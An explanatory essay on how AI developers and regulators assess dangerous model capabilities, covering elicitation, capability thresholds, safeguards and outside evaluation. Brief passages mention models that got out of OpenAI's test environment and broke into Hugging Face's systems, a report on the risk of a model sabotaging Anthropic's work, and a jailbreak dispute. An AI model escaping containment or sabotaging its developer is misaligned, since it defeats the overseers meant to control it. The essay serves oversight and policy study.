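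Anthropic's first policy set numbers for these things, including the sixfold buffer in effective compute. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the numbers with a general requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries and to estimate informally how much models would improve. It explained that specific methods go out of date and that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. The July 2026 version is even more general. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety and leaves them free to choose how they evaluate the thresholds. It acknowledges that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

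The EU's Code of Practice also asks companies to minimise under-elicitation and to match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. These standards follow the same reasoning as Clymer's bounding adversary, but they let the company decide who the adversary is and whether its testers are as capable.

Testers can put less effort into elicitation if a model is far from the danger level. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason in writing or taking the best of several answers. The company believed that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. In a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an Anthropic employee corrected this, saying that under-elicitation had been significant but the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to make them cross. This argument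 requires a very large distance, since in the same year Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on one set of tests from 0.05 to 1.00, partly by letting the model reason.

Companies have been slow to use fine-tuning in these tests. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a post by a former OpenAI employee, argues that companies should test versions specially trained for a dangerous skill, such as designing a new bioweapon. The author found that only OpenAI had committed to this, and found limited evidence that it was doing so. OpenAI has since tested a specially trained version of gpt-oss. A commenter objects that nobody can test the most capable version before release, because people keep building better scaffolds afterwards. According to a reply, companies sometimes already have specialised versions for internal use and don't seem to test even those.

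Outside reviewers give company frameworks low marks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve of them on 65 criteria, most of which are adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores range from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. For risk analysis and evaluation, the median is 17 per cent, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would still score only 39 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, because most use words like "severe" without a measurable condition.

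These scores cover much more than elicitation, and they predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy. Stelling and colleagues also graded what companies promise in writing, so a company that tests carefully but writes vaguely would score low. Vague promises are still a problem, because outsiders can't predict what the company will do or tell whether it has kept its word.

### When the evidence is inconclusive

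OpenAI begins with automated tests of proxies for the dangerous capability. For each test, it sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that would suggest that the model may have the capability. Its Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results. If no score has crossed its threshold, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. The group can also ask for deeper studies, such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory trial. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

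In 2025 Anthropic put the burden of proof on showing that a model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold. If it couldn't show this, it would act as though the model had passed the threshold.

Under OpenAI's procedure, low scores on automated tests can be enough to rule out a capability, although the company regards such scores as lower bounds on what a model could do. To be consistent, it has to set the indicative thresholds far enough below the danger level to allow for what the tests miss. OpenAI commits to accounting for this uncertainty but gives no figure for it.

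Whether a company should act on a mere possibility depends on what the safeguards cost. Let p be the probability, after testing, that the model has the dangerous capability. Let H be the expected harm if it does and the company releases it without safeguards, and K the cost of the safeguards, including the harmless uses they block. If the safeguards would prevent all the harm, the company should adopt them when

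p × H > K, or p > K/H.

If H is $2 billion and K is $20 million, the company should adopt the safeguards unless it is more than 99 per cent sure that the model lacks the capability. If K is $1 billion, it should adopt them only if the model more likely than not has the capability. Being unable to rule out a capability is therefore a good reason to adopt cheap safeguards, but may not be enough to justify very expensive ones.

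In 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had been able to adopt its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, on its own and at a reasonable cost, but that it might not be able to do so at higher levels. As an example, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes the security needed against the most capable states as "currently not possible". If a rule required such security whenever a company couldn't rule out a capability, the company might have to stop operating. Anthropic gave the high cost of these safeguards as one reason for rewriting its policy.

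Companies can also release a model without ruling out a capability by arguing that the model adds little to existing risks. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve any decision that relies heavily on this kind of argument.

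### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it. The safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and security intended to stop criminals and other non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights.

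Anthropic later described biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it had no strong evidence that the risk was high. A laboratory trial it had supported also gave ambiguous results.

By adopting the safeguards, Anthropic avoided having to settle whether the model had crossed this threshold. It still had to establish an upper bound, because its 2025 policy required a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model didn't need the next level of protection. The biological threshold for that level was the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state programme with its own experts. Treating a model as though it had passed one threshold therefore only moved the question to a higher one, where the adversary is stronger and harder for testers to match.

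Outsiders also learned little about the model from the decision. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but found that its uncertainty made its case weak. When a company adopts stronger safeguards as a precaution, outsiders can't tell whether the chance of danger was 2 or 60 per cent.

### Ruling out automated AI research

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could rule out that a model had reached its thresholds for automated AI research by showing that the model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that fails at these tasks is unlikely to be able to replace a researcher. By February 2026, Anthropic could probably no longer make this argument, since METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours.

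Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of its two thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely. But it wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, to assess how much harm the model might do if the capability judgement was mistaken.

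Two weeks later, Anthropic published the rewritten policy, in which the threshold for automated research is much higher. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic considers it crossed in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
- AI progress is at least twice as fast as it would otherwise have been and twice as fast as any earlier sustained pace, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

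A model could do the work of an entry-level researcher without meeting either condition. The second condition would not hold if AI tools dramatically sped up progress but other causes of progress weakened enough to keep the overall pace constant. Anthropic says that it wants to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement, which has proved hard to define, and that it may make sense to add earlier thresholds.

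In the formula's terms, Anthropic raised the danger level L, which makes it easier to show that C, the best that anyone could get from the model, is below L, even if the testers learn nothing new about the model. A company may therefore mean quite different abilities on two occasions when it says it has ruled out automated research, so readers have to compare the thresholds as well as the conclusions.

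METR used a similarly high threshold when it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. Without a robust time-horizon estimate, it relied on OpenAI's benchmark results and the long-term trend, which is reasonable if full automation is still well beyond what the best models can do. However, the trend is weakest as evidence when a model departs from it, which is when an outside evaluator is most needed. METR also depended partly on tests that OpenAI ran on its own model.

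### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI has two thresholds for cybersecurity. A zero-day exploit is a way to attack a program through a flaw its makers don't yet know about.

| Threshold | What the model can do | When safeguards are required |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the finding and exploiting of flaws that matter in practice | Before release, and for large-scale use inside the company |
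| Critical | Without human help, develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal | During development as well |

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had reached this conclusion the evening before, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations from the previous few days. It didn't publish any scores. OpenAI then paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, and began to monitor the model's reasoning and actions wherever it ran as an agent, including in training.

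Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that, after further evaluations, the company believed the model met the Critical threshold. Astra was the first model it had placed at this level.

This sequence shows the value of acting before the evidence is complete. If OpenAI had waited until it was sure, it would have worked with a Critical model under weaker controls for another 25 days. Unlike Anthropic's 2025 policy, OpenAI's framework doesn't make the precaution automatic, but it allows the company to prepare safeguards for a model that seems likely to cross a threshold.

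In 2025, OpenAI planned to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update its framework before any model reached that level. But according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, when Astra might already have been at that level.

The thresholds leave much to judgement. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also points out that a model could greatly increase what human hackers can do before it automates their work. Words such as "many" and "well-defended" are also open to interpretation. If Astra could break into 8 out of 40 well-defended systems, assessors might disagree about whether that counts as many, and further testing wouldn't settle the question.

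A later classification came with evidence that outsiders can partly check. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of approved customers and rated it Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, and that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classified them as highly severe. OpenAI also says the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

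These results come from real software, so they don't depend on a proxy task. They give a lower bound on what skilled researchers can do with the model, but not on what it can do alone, because OpenAI's figures don't show how much the researchers helped. Critical capability requires the model to work without human help, or from only a general goal.

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to release. By November 2026 it was relying less on those limitations. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. At each stage the company considers whether isolation, monitoring and other protections are together sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time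 to meet its safety standards. Under this approach, a reviewer can hold a model back without first showing that it is dangerous.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and the next threshold

In September 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the first of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but not the second. The first is similar to the threshold for Claude Opus 4, but covers only known kinds of chemical and biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage.

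The second concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic asks whether a well-resourced team could use the model to design and deploy such a weapon from start to finish, when it would otherwise have had to recruit a world-leading specialist. There might be only a few hundred such specialists in the world. The team might have millions of dollars and scientists with recent doctorates from top universities. Anthropic compares this with a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023.

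Placing a model above the first threshold takes much less evidence than placing it below the second. If a few beginners with the model succeed at tasks that beginners without it almost always fail, a company has good reason to treat it as above the first. To place it below the second, the company needs an upper bound on what a well-funded and highly trained team could do with the model in months or years. Testers can't safely have such a team build a weapon, so they have to use proxy tasks, and they need some of the same few hundred specialists to judge whether failing at a proxy means failing at the real task.

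A model could also save such a team a lot of time without replacing the specialist. Under the 2025 wording, which covered substantial help to a state programme, that might have crossed the threshold. Anthropic revised the second threshold in May 2026 to match more closely the threat that concerns it most. The revised threshold is more precise, but a finding that Claude Opus 5.5 is below it doesn't mean the model would be of little use to experts.

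### What regulators can check

Regulators mostly depend on developers' own frameworks. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish one. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its framework, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A developer can be shown to have broken a promise to run a specific test with a specific budget, but probably not a promise of "appropriate" elicitation, so the law may give developers a reason to promise less.

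The EU can check more directly. According to Riegler and colleagues, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for the most advanced general-purpose models since August 2026. It can request information, evaluate a model itself, and restrict the model's availability if necessary. A regulator that evaluates a model doesn't have to trust the developer's elicitation, but it still needs testers at least as good as the adversary.

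Nobody has a clear legal duty to retest a model after an outsider builds a better scaffold for it. Under the Commission's guidance, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. Writing a scaffold uses no training compute, so it doesn't trigger those duties. Riegler and colleagues argue that whoever controls the combined model and scaffold, and can foresee what it will do, should have the duty to assess it. They accept that attackers would ignore this duty, which is meant for companies and testers whose figures other people rely on.

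The US government had to make a decision of this kind at short notice in June 2026. It ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers to comply. Anthropic understood the reason to be a jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company replied that the flaws were fairly simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after researchers at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards and judged them extremely strong.

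Riegler and colleagues point out that this was largely a dispute about measurement, because there was no agreed way to say how much the jailbreak added to what people could already do. Anthropic has since proposed rating the severity of such jailbreaks from 0 to 4. A jailbreak scores 0 if a public tool can achieve the same result in a reasonable time, with an equivalent scaffold and no extra expert help. The government restored access because of the safeguards, but it had not ruled out that the models could be dangerous if somebody bypassed those safeguards.

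### Publishing results as lower bounds

All these decisions would be easier to check if developers published their results as lower bounds and stated the elicitation conditions, as Riegler and colleagues advise. For the invented model, a developer might write that it succeeded in 22 per cent of runs, using a helpful-only version with a code interpreter and a scaffold that checks its work, 2 million tokens per run, ten runs per task and no fine-tuning. Someone able to use 50 million tokens per run would then know that the model might score higher for them.

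This would take little work, since the testers already know these details. Secrecy is a more serious objection, because a detailed description of the best scaffold or training data would help attackers and might give competitors something the developer spent millions on. Anthropic allows itself to remove information from its public reports to protect public safety or trade secrets, but it must disclose the removal.

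A developer can avoid much of this problem by publishing the kinds of methods it used and the budget for each, while keeping the exact prompts, code and training examples private. But then outsiders can't tell whether the testers used the methods well. For example, a list of methods and budgets would not have revealed the sentence missing from Glazunov and Brand's first prompt.

How much a developer should do also depends on how it releases the model. Riegler and colleagues expect more monitoring from a company that runs a model on its own servers, because it can see how people elicit the model's abilities. A company that publishes the weights can't see this, so it should elicit those abilities before release.

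### Access for outside evaluators

If the details have to stay secret, the public could rely on outside evaluators who can see them. The developer's testers may all overlook the same approach, and their employer has an interest in a low score. Riegler and colleagues argue that independent evaluators therefore need the resources to run elicitation that the developer can't. To do this properly, they would need much of what the developer's testers have, such as a helpful-only version of the model, the ability to fine-tune it and a large computing budget.

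Existing commitments don't guarantee that outsiders will try to get more out of a model than its developer did. OpenAI will work with outside evaluators if it decides that a release needs deeper testing and the testing is available and feasible. Anthropic gives outside reviewers an almost complete version of its Risk Report and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can criticise the company's reasoning and its decisions about what to keep secret, but reading a report doesn't test what the model can do.

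Anthropic must also hold an outside review only if its public report leaves out important information and covers a model that the company has concluded is above the threshold for automated research. If the company mistakenly ruled this capability out, no review would be required. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can still request one, and the company has been running trial reviews that its policy doesn't require. It would be safer to require a review when a company claims that a model is just below a threshold, because an error in elicitation is most likely to change the decision in those cases.

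Deeper access is expensive, and few organisations other than AI companies and governments can pay for large fine-tuning runs or laboratory trials. An organisation that reviews Anthropic can't have a financial interest in the company, and its income shouldn't depend entirely on working with AI companies. If developers pay, evaluators may hesitate to upset them. Governments could pay instead, as Britain does for AISI, or collect a fee from all developers so that no evaluator depends on a single developer.

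Outside testing also creates a security risk. Evaluators need models with reduced safeguards, and such a model could escape or be stolen from any extra place that runs it. The models that broke into Hugging Face's systems got out of OpenAI's own test environment, and a small non-profit is unlikely to have a more secure one. In August 2026 OpenAI promised to recommend security controls to outside testers for riskier evaluations. Another solution is to let evaluators work on the developer's computers, so that the weights stay there. The developer can then see everything the evaluators try, which protects the model but makes the evaluators less independent.

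Even evaluators with good access may apply different standards. In September 2026 OpenAI called for international standards that would include shared definitions of high-quality evidence, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Such a standard could specify the budget, skill and time of the adversary assumed for each threshold. Two companies that both claimed to have ruled out dangerous help for novices would then at least have used the same definition of a novice in their tests.
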